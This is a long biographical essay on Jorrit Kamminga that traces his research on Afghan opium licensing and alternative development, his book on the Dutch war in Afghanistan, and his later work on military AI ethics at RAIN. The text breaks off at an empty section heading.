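# Jorrit Kamminga: from Afghanistan and drug policy research to the ethics of military AI

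## Who is Jorrit Kamminga, and what did he study?

Jorrit Kamminga (born 1976) is a Dutch political scientist who works on the policy and ethics of artificial intelligence in defence. Before that, he worked for about fifteen years on Afghanistan, illicit drugs and the link between security and development, mostly for a think tank and then for the aid organisation Oxfam. In January 2021 he joined RAIN, a company that covers AI and defence, and in 2022 he was director of its ethics division, RAIN Ethics.

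People who follow the debate on military AI are most likely to know Jorrit Kamminga from his articles. In September 2022 the US defence site War on the Rocks published his "More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile", about AI ethics in defence, the principles and practices meant to govern how armed forces design, buy and use AI. In March 2023 *National Defense Magazine* published "Ukraine a Living Lab for AI Warfare", which he wrote with Robin Fontes.

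Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. For example, a small drone that films crops can also help a gunner correct artillery fire. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same wording in its directive on the subject. A drone whose pilot picks every target from a distant base is not an autonomous weapon, however much software keeps it in the air. Neither is a program that gives an officer a list of suggested targets, as long as the officer decides whether to strike. Much military AI therefore falls outside the definition, though it can still affect who gets killed.

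### Career

In outline, his career runs as follows:

- **Dutch embassy in Madrid** (dates unknown): he worked in the political section.
- **Senlis Council, later the International Council on Security and Development (ICOS)** (dates uncertain; he was publishing on Afghan opium by November 2006): he worked for this think tank in Paris, London, Kabul, Kandahar and Lashkar Gah.
- **Clingendael, the Netherlands Institute of International Relations** (February 2012 to March 2023): associate fellow.
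- **Oxfam** (more than six years, until January 2021): various positions concerned with conflict and peacebuilding.
- **RAIN** (from January 2021): at first as director of the ethics division.

Kamminga held the Clingendael fellowship throughout his years at Oxfam and for his first two years at RAIN, so it was evidently an affiliation alongside his main job. He also produced work for a general audience: a documentary about Russian veterans of the Soviet war in Afghanistan (2009), a four-part video series about young Afghans (2011), a graphic story about an Afghan policewoman (2020) and a Dutch book on the Netherlands' twenty years in the country (2021).

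The order of Kamminga's employers is fairly reliable, but the exact months are less so. Most of the biographical record consists of author notes, staff pages and press releases, which people usually write about themselves or their employees. These are decent evidence of the job title he held on the day of publication, but they don't reliably show when a job began or how much it mattered.

The best check on the middle of Kamminga's career is the *Bulletin on Narcotics* (2017), a journal of the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) for which he guest-edited an issue. It lists him as a "Senior Fellow" of Clingendael and as strategic policy adviser for Afghanistan at Oxfam Novib, Oxfam's Dutch branch. This confirms both affiliations, but other sources use "associate" instead of "senior". He may have held both titles at different times, or one of them may be imprecise.

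The months given above for the fellowship come from user-edited encyclopaedia text and are best treated as probable. The author page in Clingendael's own magazine, Clingendael Spectator's *Jorrit Kamminga*, doesn't confirm them. It lists ten articles, nine on Afghanistan and one on Colombia, with no position or dates. User-edited text can also be out of date. An undated copy of one such entry, also titled *Jorrit Kamminga*, still lists him as director of "RAIN+ Ethics", but later sources give a different title.

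### Education and the doctoral thesis

Kamminga's doctorate is the only part of his education that is well established. He holds a PhD in international relations from the University of Valencia in Spain, according to *Jorrit Kamminga*, an author profile on the website Food for Transformation. He received it in July 2014, though some references to the thesis give 2013. He may have finished the thesis in 2013 and defended it the following year, but this is a guess.

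His earlier degrees are less well documented. The same undated encyclopaedia copy has the category label "University of Groningen alumni", but its text gives no degree, subject or year to support it. Groningen is a plausible place for a Dutch political scientist to have studied, but whether he did is unconfirmed. The evidence that he was a visiting scholar at the London School of Economics is only slightly better. The entry links to the school, including its Department of Sociology, but doesn't explain what he did there or when.

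Kamminga's doctorate was on alternative development, which refers to programmes that give farmers of illegal drug crops other ways to earn a living. The main crops are coca, used to make cocaine, and opium poppy, used to make heroin. Farmers had grown both for centuries before the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 brought illicit cultivation into international narcotics law.

In the 1970s and 1980s, the usual approach to reducing drug cultivation was crop substitution, which meant persuading farmers to replace illegal crops with legal ones. But opium keeps for a long time and traders often come to the village to pay cash for it, while fruit has to reach a buyer by a passable road before it rots. Without the road and the buyer, free seedlings do little to make switching worthwhile. Later programmes therefore addressed rural poverty more broadly, including all the ways farmers made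 a living.

UNODC's current definition reflects that shift. Its *Alternative development* describes the aim as reducing the vulnerabilities that draw people into growing these crops, and eventually eliminating the crops. UNODC reasons that drug production weakens the rule of law, so legal businesses grow more slowly and attract less investment. Organised crime and violence also gain strength, which makes illegal crops even more attractive. Support for the legal economy is supposed to break this cycle and, over time, bring in the investment and infrastructure that would keep it from restarting. This account explains why UNODC thinks its programmes ought to work, but it is not evidence that they do.

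The definition also has two goals that can conflict. A programme might leave farmers better off without removing much coca, or remove the coca and leave them destitute, and which of these counts as a failure depends on which goal matters more. The UN General Assembly's 1998 definition leans towards the crops, describing alternative development as a process for preventing and eliminating illicit cultivation through rural development. The conflict between the goals also leads to a practical dispute over whether farmers must destroy their crop before they receive help or only once they have another income. Someone who cares mainly about reducing the area under cultivation will be tempted to require destruction first, but a poor family must then give up its income in exchange for a promise.

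The drug-policy scholar Buxton, in *Drug Control and Development*, goes further and blames the control system itself. On her account, limiting cultivation put a disproportionate burden on growing regions in the global South, and the 1961 convention and the American "war on drugs" of the 1970s then entrenched the treatment of narcotics as a matter of security and law enforcement. Coercive eradication did not end the growing of coca and opium poppy, which reached record highs after 2015. Those highs are evidence against eradication, but they don't show that alternative development would have done better, since governments often ran the two side by side.

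Kamminga's thesis, *Towards an International Economic Security Regime for Alternative Development...*, focuses on international support for alternative livelihoods in Colombia. In international relations, a "regime" is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures that states come to expect of one another in a particular area, such as trade or nuclear non-proliferation. "Economic security", in development, usually means an income that people can count on.

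An international economic security regime for alternative development would be a standing arrangement under which states share responsibility for the livelihoods of people who give up drug crops. It would differ from most aid projects, which a donor can start, shrink or drop as its budget and politics change. It would also make drug control more balanced. The drug treaties oblige states to suppress illegal cultivation, but support for the farmers this harms has been largely voluntary. Lasting support matters to a farmer deciding whether to pull up coca bushes, because a new orchard may take years to bear fruit and a project may end before then.

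One objection is that states are reluctant to make binding promises to spend money abroad, and a regime without such promises might only produce more declarations. Another is that if growing coca qualifies a village for help, neighbouring villages have a reason to plant it too. Programmes can reduce this incentive by supporting whole districts, but that costs more.

Colombia is a natural place to test an idea like this because it is one of the three Andean countries that grow nearly all the world's coca, and armed groups there drew money from the trade for decades. It also received large amounts of foreign support for both eradication and rural development, so a researcher can study what outside help did under difficult conditions. But it is hard to isolate the effect of any one programme in wartime Colombia. When coca disappears from a valley, the cause may be a new road, a spraying campaign,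 a change in the price of coca or the arrival of a different armed group. A finding from Colombia also would not automatically apply to the Afghan provinces where Kamminga had worked, which had a different crop and a much weaker state.

He stayed with the subject after his doctorate, working as a consultant on UNODC's *World Drug Report 2015*, which had a chapter on alternative development. He also edited the special issue of the *Bulletin on Narcotics*, a journal the UN has published since 1949. An open call for articles went out in December 2015, and the issue contained five academic articles besides the introduction, some of which drew lessons from projects on the ground. In the issue, Me and Kamminga (2018) described alternative development as a "development-driven strategy", which puts them closer to those who emphasize farmers' needs than to those who count hectares of drug crops.

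He was again a consultant for the 2022 *World Drug Report*. In an article for Food for Transformation, he pointed out that it was the first edition to highlight the connection between illicit drugs and the environment. He wanted drug policy to become greener and facts to inform that debate. By then he had been at RAIN for more than a year, so his work on drugs overlapped with his work on AI for a while.

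## What did he argue about Afghanistan, drugs and security?

Kamminga's early work was on opium licensing, which lets farmers legally grow opium poppy, under control, for medicines such as morphine. The Senlis Council proposed it for Afghanistan in 2005, when the country supplied nearly 90 per cent of the world's illegal opium. In *Feasibility Study on Opium Licensing in Afghanistan*, Warner, Facchini and colleagues (2005) counted 356,000 households of small farmers who relied on the crop for access to land and credit.

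It is hard to tell how much of that study is Kamminga's. The cover lists him among fifteen people from the Senlis Council, alongside academics from Kabul, Ghent, Calgary, Toronto, Lisbon and Wageningen. David Spivack edited the study, and Kamminga was not on the editorial team. The proposal is best treated as the Council's, although Kamminga later argued for it under his own name. The notes on contributors show that he had been a drug policy consultant for the Council since 2003, and that he did study at Groningen, where he took a degree in international relations with a final thesis on links between terrorism and the drug trade.

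### How opium licensing would work

The Single Convention of 1961 lets states license poppy growing for medicine, and Turkey, India, Australia and France were already doing so. Warner and colleagues argued that Afghanistan could make morphine and codeine at home, even for export, without asking the UN's Economic and Social Council for approval. It would need that approval to export raw opium, so processing the opium inside the country had a legal advantage.

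A farmer would get a licence for a particular field. The researchers suggested looking into poppies with a distinctive flower colour, so that an inspector could tell a licensed field from an illegal one by sight. They also wanted to test a variety low in morphine and rich in thebaine, another raw material for painkillers, because traffickers would find this variety harder to turn into heroin.

Village elders would then watch over the crop through the jirga and the shura, the councils that settle disputes in much of rural Afghanistan, with support from the police and international forces. The Council chose the elders because many poppy districts had village councils but almost no Afghan state presence. The plan rested on two years of field research, according to *How to beat the opium economy* (2006), a Clingendael opinion article in favour of it.

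In the later version of the plan, which the Council called "Poppy for Medicine", villagers would make morphine tablets themselves. MacDonald (2009), the Council's founder, told a US Senate hearing that this would create rural jobs. Morphine also sells for far more than the opium used to make it, and the Council wanted farmers to receive part of the difference. Villages would also have to grow other crops, since licensing was meant to support them only until they had other ways to earn a living. An amnesty would bring in people higher up the illegal trade, who would otherwise have good reason to sabotage the scheme.

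The plan also had a military purpose. A farmer with an illegal crop needs protection against the police, and in the south the Taliban often provided it. MacDonald said a legal buyer would "drive a wedge" between farming communities and the insurgency. She thought that destroying the crop without a quick alternative had brought only more poverty and more support for the Taliban.

Kamminga also worked on crop eradication. The International Drug Policy Consortium's page for its *Impact assessment of crop eradication in Afghanistan and lessons learned* (2007) links the study to him, Francisco Thoumi, James MacGregor and Camilla Andersson. The study compared Afghanistan with Latin America and South East Asia.

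### The objections

The Council launched its study at a conference in Kabul in September 2005. Habibullah Qaderi, the Afghan minister of counter narcotics, rejected it that morning, before its release. "There would be anarchy in the country now," he said, according to Drug War Chronicle's *On the Scene I* (2005). UNODC also rejected the plan, arguing that the world already had enough opium for medicine, that a legal buyer could not pay farmers enough, and that the scheme would send them the wrong message. The Afghan government and UNODC also believed that licensing would encourage more farmers to grow poppies, as Development and Cooperation's *EP in favour of medicinal opium* reported, and they saw no way to stop growers from also supplying the black market.

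The Council argued that licensing could hardly worsen diversion, the leaking of legal opium into the illegal trade, because all Afghan opium already went to that trade. This doesn't address the worry that farmers would plant more poppy. If traffickers want 4,000 tonnes a year and a legal buyer wants another 500, farmers can plant more and sell to both. The percentage going to traffickers would then fall, but the amount would stay the same.

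Price was an even bigger problem. In *Anatomy of a Fallacy* (2008), the South Asia scholar Frédéric Grare compared the prices. India paid its licensed farmers an average of $26 for a kilogram of opium in 2004–05. The Council thought that Afghanistan could pay $52 if the state took a smaller cut, but the illegal price in 2005 was $102. Traffickers could also pay more if they had to, because the farmer's price is a small part of heroin's final sale price.

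The Council answered that farmers would prefer a steady, legal income to a larger illegal one, and some probably would. But Grare pointed out that this only works if growing illegally is risky, and that law enforcement in rural Afghanistan was too weak to make it so. He also doubted that village councils would police the crop. Their members came from the communities that lived off it, so the Council was asking them to act against their neighbours' interests and often their own.

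The two sides also disagreed about whether there was a morphine shortage. Warner and colleagues noted that seven rich countries used 77 per cent of the world's morphine in 2002, while people elsewhere died in pain. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the UN body that oversees legal supply, said there was a surplus, and Grare reported that stocks of raw opiate material had risen from 400 tonnes in 2000 to 850 tonnes in 2003. Both sides were right, because measured demand leaves out patients who need morphine but have no doctor, prescription or money.

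Afghanistan is the best example. Its official morphine requirement for 2007 was 3 kilograms, for 31 million people, according to Cappato (2007), in *Report with a proposal for a European Parliament recommendation to the Council*. At 2005 yields, less than one hectare of poppy would have met that requirement, and the country had more than 100,000 hectares. Afghan patients lacked a health service that could prescribe and pay for the drug, and more licensed poppy would not have given them one.

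The Council's precedents were also weaker than they seemed. MacDonald told the senators that licensing had worked in Turkey and India. But in the 1960s Turkish farmers grew more than their legal quotas and sold the surplus abroad, and Turkey had a far stronger state than Afghanistan. Of the twelve countries that grew poppy legally when Grare was writing, eleven used mechanised farming to harvest the dried plant, known as poppy straw. Only India collected opium by hand, as Afghan farmers did. Opium is compact and easy to hide, so it's much harder to track than straw.

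The critics had the better case on price and control. But the Council was asking for a trial, which could have settled some of this by testing whether a village would hand over its opium for half the illegal price. A trial in a few villages would still not have shown what would happen across a province once traffickers started to bid against the scheme.

### The vote in 2007 and what came of it

The Council had its biggest political success on 25 October 2007, when the European Parliament backed pilot projects by 368 votes to 49, with 25 abstentions. *Production of opium for medical purposes in Afghanistan* (2007), the text it passed, was only a recommendation to the EU's member governments, which could ignore it. It was also more cautious than the draft by Marco Cappato, the Italian member who steered it through committee. The full parliament added strict on-site surveillance, monitoring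 by an international organisation, and a way to keep the pilots out of regions that had recently cut back on poppy growing.

Choosing where to hold a pilot was difficult. Cappato suggested provinces with little poppy and reasonable security. MacDonald wanted the south, where the Taliban were strong and where Helmand alone grew half the country's opium. Little learned from a trial in a quiet province would have applied to Helmand, where a trial might have been impossible to supervise.

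Neither happened in the years that followed. The British Foreign Office had also considered a licensing scheme, but dropped it because the American and Afghan governments were firmly against it. In October 2009 the Council, by then called ICOS, was still asking for its first pilot projects. As a fallback, it proposed buying up a single illegal harvest under an amnesty to test morphine production.

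Kamminga stated his own support for licensing most clearly two years later, when he was ICOS's director of policy research and a visiting doctoral student in sociology at the London School of Economics. In *Addressing the elephant in the room*, Kamminga (2011) called for a licensing pilot in the next planting season. He presented licensing as a stopgap for the 1.6 million Afghans who depended directly on poppy, until other livelihoods became available and paid enough. He also wanted more money for those livelihoods, and he complained that drug policy targeted farmers and shopkeepers while President Karzai pardoned traffickers.

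In the same article he argued that opium should be one of NATO's top strategic security concerns, since the UN estimated that the Taliban made £80 million a year from it. NATO leaders had hardly mentioned it at their Lisbon summit the previous November. His later review of what the coalition had tried in Afghanistan covered eradication, alternative development and interdiction (raids on traffickers and laboratories), but not licensing.

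### Why the alarm about opium failed

That review is part of Kamminga's *States simply do not care*, which the *International Journal of Drug Policy* published in 2019. The article is his most substantial academic work on Afghanistan and deals with securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify exceptional measures. In the theory, which comes from the political scientists Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, someone, not necessarily a government, makes a "securitising move" by declaring that the survival of something people value, usually the state, is threatened. The move succeeds only if the audience believes it. The issue then leaves ordinary politics, and emergency measures become acceptable.

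Several scholars had used the theory to explain why drug prohibition lasts. Crick, for example, argued in 2012 that governments keep finding new drug threats, and that each one renews their commitment to the treaties. Buxton linked securitisation to the American military's growing role in drug control overseas.

Kamminga thought that they had overestimated the influence of the drug treaties and misinterpreted the use of soldiers in drug control. If fear of drugs held the system together, he argued, countries would be following the same rules, but Uruguay and Colorado had legalised cannabis, Bolivia had its own system for coca, and Spain had cannabis clubs. He also argued that armies can take part in drug control without anyone believing that the state is about to fall.

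Kamminga went too far when he wrote that the drug treaties were never binding, since treaties bind the states that join them. The drug treaties do lack strong means of punishing states that violate them, which is enough to support his argument.

Afghanistan was his test case, and officials there and abroad made many "securitising moves", or attempts to present drugs as a security threat. From 2006 Antonio Maria Costa, the head of UNODC, repeatedly linked opium to terrorism and called on NATO to act. General Dan McNeill, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan in 2007 and 2008, said that when he saw a poppy field he saw it turning into money, and then into roadside bombs and Kalashnikovs.

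Kamminga then argued that if governments had believed this, they would have made fighting opium a top goal in its own right. Foreign troops would have taken a direct part, and the coalition would probably have sprayed the fields from the air. In practice, the troops mostly supplied intelligence and logistics. The United States pushed for spraying, but the Afghan government and several allies disagreed. President Obama sent 30,000 more soldiers, mostly to the southern provinces where poppy grew, but they didn't get a broad anti-opium mission either. In 2009 the United States stopped supporting large-scale eradication.

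Efforts to reduce poppy cultivation came in bursts. After cultivation rose by 64 per cent in 2004, American money and local politics helped bring about a ban in Nangarhar province that cut poppy there by 96 per cent. In Helmand, a large British and American programme reduced poppy inside its area from 2008, while farmers outside it planted more. Neither reduction lasted. Cultivation reached 328,000 hectares in 2017, of which 0.2 per cent was eradicated that year. American aircraft began bombing drug laboratories that November and had carried out 75 strikes by April 2018, but the campaign seems to have petered out by the end of that year.

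Spending on alternative development was also small. According to his editorial with Me, donors spent $245 million a year on it worldwide between 2002 and 2013, or 0.2 per cent of development aid.

All this is good evidence that opium was never the coalition's first priority, but it's weaker evidence for the title, because governments don't usually spend heavily on things they simply do not care about. By Kamminga's own figures, the United States spent an average of $566 million a year on fighting Afghan drugs from 2002 to 2016, or about $8.5 billion in total.

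His inference also has a gap. He reasons that governments that feared for their survival would have taken extreme measures, and that since they mostly didn't, they can't have been afraid. But people sometimes avoid an extreme measure because they expect it to make the danger worse. Kamminga himself reports that commanders avoided eradication partly because it would turn villagers against them. A general convinced that opium fed the insurgency could have opposed spraying for the same reason. Kamminga could fairly answer that this only confirms that beating the insurgency came first, but that again supports his claim about priorities, not the one about indifference.

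A second difficulty is his use of spraying as evidence. He treats the absence of spraying in Afghanistan as a sign that securitisation failed there, but he attributes the massive spraying of coca in Colombia to militarised drug policy rather than fear for the state's survival. Both can be true if spraying is necessary for successful securitisation but doesn't prove that it succeeded. It is then hard to say what would prove it. He also concedes that some audiences, such as members of the US Congress, may have been convinced for a while.

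His warning that the presence of soldiers in a poppy field doesn't prove securitisation still holds despite these objections, and it usefully corrects the earlier work. The article also reads partly like an account of why his own campaign failed. He had made a milder version of Costa's case in 2011, and NATO hadn't listened to either of them.

### The Dutch war and its end

In January 2011 Kamminga gave evidence to the Dutch parliament on the police training mission that went to Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, later that year. At Oxfam his work turned to Afghan women, who were the subject of reports on peace talks and policing between 2014 and 2021 and of his graphic story, *Zahra*.

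His book *Je wordt bedankt Bin Laden* (roughly "Thanks a lot, Bin Laden") came out on 11 September 2021, less than a month after the Taliban took Kabul. He had spent two and a half years on it, and told the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator (2021) that finishing it was hell. Towards the end, he was adding cities every day to a table of those the Taliban had captured.

Five chapters follow the Dutch parliament through twenty years of debate. MPs argued at length over whether a mission was for fighting or for reconstruction, and over how to keep it separate from the American hunt for terrorists. He found that these arguments made little difference to whether the troops went. A bloc of centrist parties with about 100 of the 150 seats nearly always voted yes, a pattern he calls the "mission machine". The one exception was in 2010, when a planned second extension of the mission in Uruzgan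 province fell through.

Kamminga cites the official review of the Kunduz mission, which found that the government had made the situation look rosier than it was. MPs were indignant, but most still judged the mission positive on balance. He also notes that when it emerged that civil servants felt pressure to report good news, the cabinet put an article on the government intranet asking them to be truthful.

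The book argues more broadly that the war was a huge overreaction to a terrorist attack. In Militaire Spectator, Kamminga said that the coalition should have provided basic security and looked much harder for a political settlement instead of trying to build a state, which he said outsiders can't do for Afghanistan. He thought that diplomacy and development should have led, but the military side had dominated for twenty years. In 2009, when he was making the documentary *Afghanistan: Land of Wonders*, Russian veterans had already asked him what on earth the Dutch were doing in Uruzgan, which the Soviet army had never considered strategic.

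He was less critical of the training of Afghan forces, and denied that it was to blame for their collapse. He also expected the Dutch investment in education and access to information to benefit Afghans eventually, though he admitted it would not help them in the short term.

The claim about a settlement is the hardest to check, because nobody knows what the Taliban would have accepted in 2002 or 2009. Kamminga grants that a deal would have been difficult and says only that the coalition could have done far more to bring one closer. His own reading of the Taliban was not always right. He expected them to use their strong position at the Doha talks to get a share in government. In his written evidence to the Dutch parliament's defence committee on 25 August 2021, *Schriftelijke inbreng voor rondetafelgesprek Tweede Kamercommissie Defensie* (Kamminga, 2021), he noted that there were still hopes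 for a shared government. Two weeks later the Taliban announced a cabinet of their own members. He is modest about such judgements and prefers to be known as someone who follows Afghanistan rather than as an expert on it.

The rest of that evidence holds up better. Kamminga told the committee that the Taliban had advanced so quickly mainly by making deals with local leaders, who would now expect something in return. If the rewards came too late or went only to some groups, the alliance could break up and fighting could resume. He therefore urged the Netherlands to keep talking to the new rulers and sending aid, for the sake of Afghans rather than the regime. Even before Kabul fell that year, about 18.4 million Afghans, nearly half the population, had needed humanitarian help. He returned to the point in a Clingendael Spectator article whose title warns that harsh sanctions against the Taliban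 undermine the right to food.

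## How did he come to direct RAIN Ethics, and what does he do now?

Kamminga's move into military AI reunited him with Norine MacDonald, for whom he had already worked. MacDonald founded the Senlis Council in 2002 and defended opium licensing before the US Senate. She also founded RAIN. The Alphen Group, a network of security specialists, lists her as founder and president of both organisations in its short biography, *Norine MacDonald*.

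MacDonald also came to AI late. She had been a lawyer in Canada before she started the Council, and was later a visiting fellow at the National Defense University in Washington. In 2020 she published an article with George Howell about competition in AI and drones, and that September she completed a course at MIT's business school on AI's implications for business strategy. If the date usually given is right, Kamminga left Oxfam for RAIN four months later.

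His reasons are not on record. The obvious guess is that MacDonald invited him, though neither of them seems to have said so publicly. His known publications until then were about drugs, Afghanistan and peacebuilding. He therefore brought RAIN experience of how armies and ministries make decisions, but had no obvious technical background in AI.

Some of the other people around the company also have ties to the war in Afghanistan. One of its advisers was General John Nicholson, who commanded the US and NATO forces there from 2016 to 2018. The US Army gave MacDonald two civilian awards in 2018.

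### What RAIN sold in 2022

In 2022 the company was called RAIN Research Group and mainly did research. It was headquartered in Alexandria, Virginia, a few miles from the Pentagon, and had retired senior officers on its advisory board. In a press release that June, RAIN Research Group (2022) said its reports were for startups, venture capital firms, analysts and national security executives.

Kamminga was the lead author of one of its main products, the RAIN 500, a report on 500 people shaping AI and defence in the United States, their institutions and the links between them. Some were included for their technical work, others for their influence on policy, ethics or regulation. In a second release that July, RAIN Research Group (2022) quoted Kamminga as saying that the sector was as much about people as technology, including those who "shape the political framework" for using new products.

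A startup might pay for this because a good directory shortens the search for the right officials. A company with a new program for sorting drone footage, for example, may not know which Pentagon office has money for it, who wrote the requirement, or which official could block the purchase on legal grounds.

The quality of the RAIN 500 is harder to judge. The value of such a list depends on who is missing from it, and RAIN did not explain in either announcement how it had picked the 500. RAIN's description of the report as the first comprehensive one of its kind is a sales claim.

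Howell, who ran the industry division, wrote a companion directory called the RAIN VC. It covered 40 venture capital firms and 150 venture-backed companies that held contracts with the US military or intelligence agencies. Two other analysts wrote about aircraft and other platforms that stay in the stratosphere for long periods and that armed forces can use for surveillance. Peter Wilcox ran a data division that mapped the relationships involved.

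Kamminga's division, RAIN Ethics, advised clients and produced sixty-second videos and introductory papers called primers. He described its work in two different ways within a month. In June he said that AI's effect on defence "mandates a re-examination of the ethics of war", which is a job for a philosopher and could lead to conclusions that no client would like. In July he said that the division helped clients understand the political, legal and ethical arguments and prepare for new regulation. One person can do both, but the second is closer to compliance consulting, which clients will more readily pay for.

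Kamminga's description also leaves unclear what preparing for regulation involved. A drone company that hears about a coming rule on human oversight might redesign its control software or lobby for weaker wording.

The surviving public record of RAIN Ethics is mostly the company's description of it and the articles Kamminga wrote around that time. RAIN gave no figures for how many clients took its advice and no examples of what they did with it.

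### From reports to a business network

By 2023 the company had changed its name to RAIN Defense + AI, and that June it launched RAINCLOUD, an online business network for the defence sector. Members can contact each other, join specialist groups, publish their views on the industry and set up a "product booth". In August the company opened a hub in Stornoway, in Scotland's Outer Hebrides, with a team of four and a grant from the regional development agency (RAIN Defense + AI, *RAINCLOUD, a Defense + AI Platform Launches in Stornoway, Scotland*, 2023). It also had offices in Washington and Abu Dhabi, and its chief executive, Emmanuel Reinert, was based in the United Arab Emirates.

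By April 2026 the network had more than 6,600 vetted members in over 100 countries, according to Nicholson MacDonald Group (2026), a consultancy that MacDonald founded with General Nicholson. The founders' own figure counts people who have joined, so it doesn't show how many log in, pay, or have ever found a customer there. Membership is by invitation, but the company encourages people to request one.

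In the same release, the consultancy announced a second network, RAINCLOUD UKRAINA, which would take the business beyond defence by introducing foreign companies to Ukrainian partners in sectors such as finance, energy, infrastructure and IT. According to *Rebuilding Ukraine* (Miller, von Friedeburg and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute of the bank Citi, companies would join by invitation and go through due diligence, so that investors had some reason to trust suppliers they had never met. The platform would also provide local data on the economy and infrastructure, so that investors didn't have to treat the whole country as equally dangerous.

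The company's data suggested that 60 to 70 per cent of Ukrainian territory was not high risk. But Miller and colleagues pointed out that most of the need for reconstruction is in the frontline regions of the east, while private money will probably go to the safer west. Better data might speed up investment in places like Lviv, but it won't reduce the danger to factories near the front.

The platform fills one box in Citi's survey of Ukraine's entire reconstruction, though Nicholson MacDonald Group said the report had featured it as "a key case study". The report credits MacDonald, Reinert and Kamminga as contributors, so the box is better evidence of how the company presents its product than of what the bank thinks of it. That same month, the company was showing a prototype and looking for organisations to help speed up the build, although the box gives the impression that the platform was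 already helping firms assess risk.

Nicholson hoped to launch the platform at the Ukraine Recovery Conference in Gdańsk on 25 and 26 June 2026. The conference took place on those dates, according to *Reflections from URC 2026* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. But there is no known public report that RAINCLOUD UKRAINA launched there or has launched since. The business may have launched it quietly, but it issued a press release even for an office in Stornoway, so a delay seems more likely.

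### Kamminga's titles since 2022

The dated evidence for his positions is thin:

- **June and July 2022:** director of RAIN Ethics, in both of the company's press releases.
- **December 2024:** Senior Consultant for Policy at RAINCLOUD. This rests on user-edited encyclopaedia text that cites the company's team page.
- **April 2026:** "VP-Global" of RAINCLOUD Group, in the list of contributors to Citi's report. "VP" presumably stands for vice-president.

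He was also the press contact for the April 2026 announcement of the Ukraine platform. He had been the contact for the July 2022 release too, while running the ethics division, so this doesn't necessarily mean he had moved into public relations. In a small company, one person may write the primer, compile the directory and answer journalists.

The word "ethics" dropped out of his title sometime between the summer of 2022 and the end of 2024. It is less clear whether his work changed too. A policy consultant may still work mostly on ethics, and the title "VP-Global" doesn't specify his duties. The company didn't mention an ethics division when it opened the Stornoway hub or in its April 2026 announcement. Both announcements were about the network, so the omission doesn't prove that the division had closed, but there is no sign that it still operates.

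April 2026 is also the latest date for which there is evidence of his job. He may have changed positions since.

### Ethics for paying clients

The main worry about an ethics division in a company like RAIN is that the defence industry pays for it. An adviser who keeps telling startups not to build things will soon have none left to advise. As far as its announcements show, RAIN sold research and contacts, so Kamminga had no company weapon to defend. But RAIN stood to gain if the sector grew, and in July 2022 it said that the United States had to adopt new technology more quickly to remain competitive in defence. One of its analysts called the militarisation of the stratosphere "unstoppable". If that is right, an ethicist can discuss how it should happen, but there is little point in asking whether it should.

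Even if nobody lies, a commercial interest can affect which questions get asked. A client that makes targeting software benefits from a primer on keeping a human in control of it, but would be much less pleased with one arguing that nobody should sell the software to a particular government. RAINCLOUD probably made the problem worse, because a network becomes more valuable as more companies join it, so its owner has a reason not to offend any of them.

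There is still a good case for working inside the industry. Long before a soldier sees the product, companies make many of the important choices, such as what data to train it on, what the operator sees on the screen and how easily the operator can call off an attack. Someone who talks to engineers and buyers at that stage may be able to get a design changed cheaply, which an academic who first hears about the system after a bad strike can't do.

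Small startups also rarely employ an ethicist. A sixty-second video may be the only ethics training a founder ever gets, which makes it worth producing, though its effect is likely to be small. After compiling the RAIN 500, Kamminga must have had a fair idea of whose agreement was needed to turn an ethical principle into a purchasing rule.

His earlier employer, the Senlis Council, also had an interest to protect. It had staked its reputation on opium licensing, so its staff had good reason to play down the policy's problems. But European foundations backed the council, so it could tell Washington and London that eradication was failing without losing a customer. RAIN would have risked more by criticising the Pentagon or its suppliers in the same way.

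The most convincing evidence of Kamminga's independence would be a case where his advice hurt RAIN's business, for example if the company had turned a client away or he had publicly criticised a company in its network. No such case is on record, but advice to clients is usually confidential, so one could have gone unnoticed. There is also no evidence that RAIN told him what to write. His employer's interests don't make his arguments wrong, but they are a reason to check what his articles leave out, especially recommendations that would cost defence companies money.

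## What has he argued about AI in war?

Kamminga's known public arguments about military AI appear in two articles, from September 2022 and March 2023. In the first, *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile* (Kamminga, 2022), he warned that AI ethics might be the first casualty of future wars.

### Speed and "ethical due care"

He put much of the blame on speed. Over the previous decade, American defence institutions had adopted Silicon Valley habits such as quick prototyping, constant software updates and reliance on venture-backed startups. Kamminga thought this left less room for "ethical due care", by which he meant making sure that a system is safe, reliable, fair, transparent and unlikely to cause unintended or disproportionate harm.

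Suppose a program picks out military trucks in drone footage. Checking it properly means testing it in snow and on tractors and ambulances, and watching how operators respond to its mistakes. That can take months. If the company ships a new version every two weeks, soldiers will never use the version the testers approved.

The warning sat awkwardly with the call for faster adoption from RAIN Research Group, which is a small point in favour of his independence.

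His bolder claim was that AI ethics had become little more than a by-product of fear. Governments worried about losing to a "near-peer", a rival almost as strong, and gave ethics whatever attention was left over. The fear could also reinforce itself, because a state that builds AI weapons in case its rival does gives the rival a reason to build them too.

As evidence he cited the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose final report urged the country to move faster before China gained a decisive lead. The report did not tell the Pentagon to set up proper ethical checks first. He also cited Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022, which promised to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. He found that ethics was also missing from military planners' scenarios of future war, such as "hyperwar", in which machines make nearly all the decisions.

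This is a bit unfair to the American commission, which wrote at length about responsible AI but didn't make it a condition for going ahead. Kamminga also doesn't separate ethical rules that help an army fight from those that hinder it. A general preparing to fight China wants software that doesn't mistake a school bus for a missile launcher, so competition gives armies a reason to test for errors. Kamminga himself wrote that tools for finding bias and mistakes matter for military operations too. Competition mostly threatens the rules that hinder an army in battle, such as a slower approval process or a ban on attacking certain targets.

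Later writers have disagreed about how much influence ethics has lost over war. The political theorist Schwarz (2025) argued in *On the new demise of ethics* that ethics "has taken a leave of absence" from war as AI becomes part of the military's basic infrastructure. But *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) described a growing body of guidance from defence organisations on how to apply their principles. Both can be right, because an army can publish a lot of guidance that changes few decisions. The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska suspected something similar, saying in Asser Institute's *[Interview] Klaudia Klonowska* (2025) that developments in defence didn't match the calls for human judgement.

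### Four readings of the Pentagon's principles

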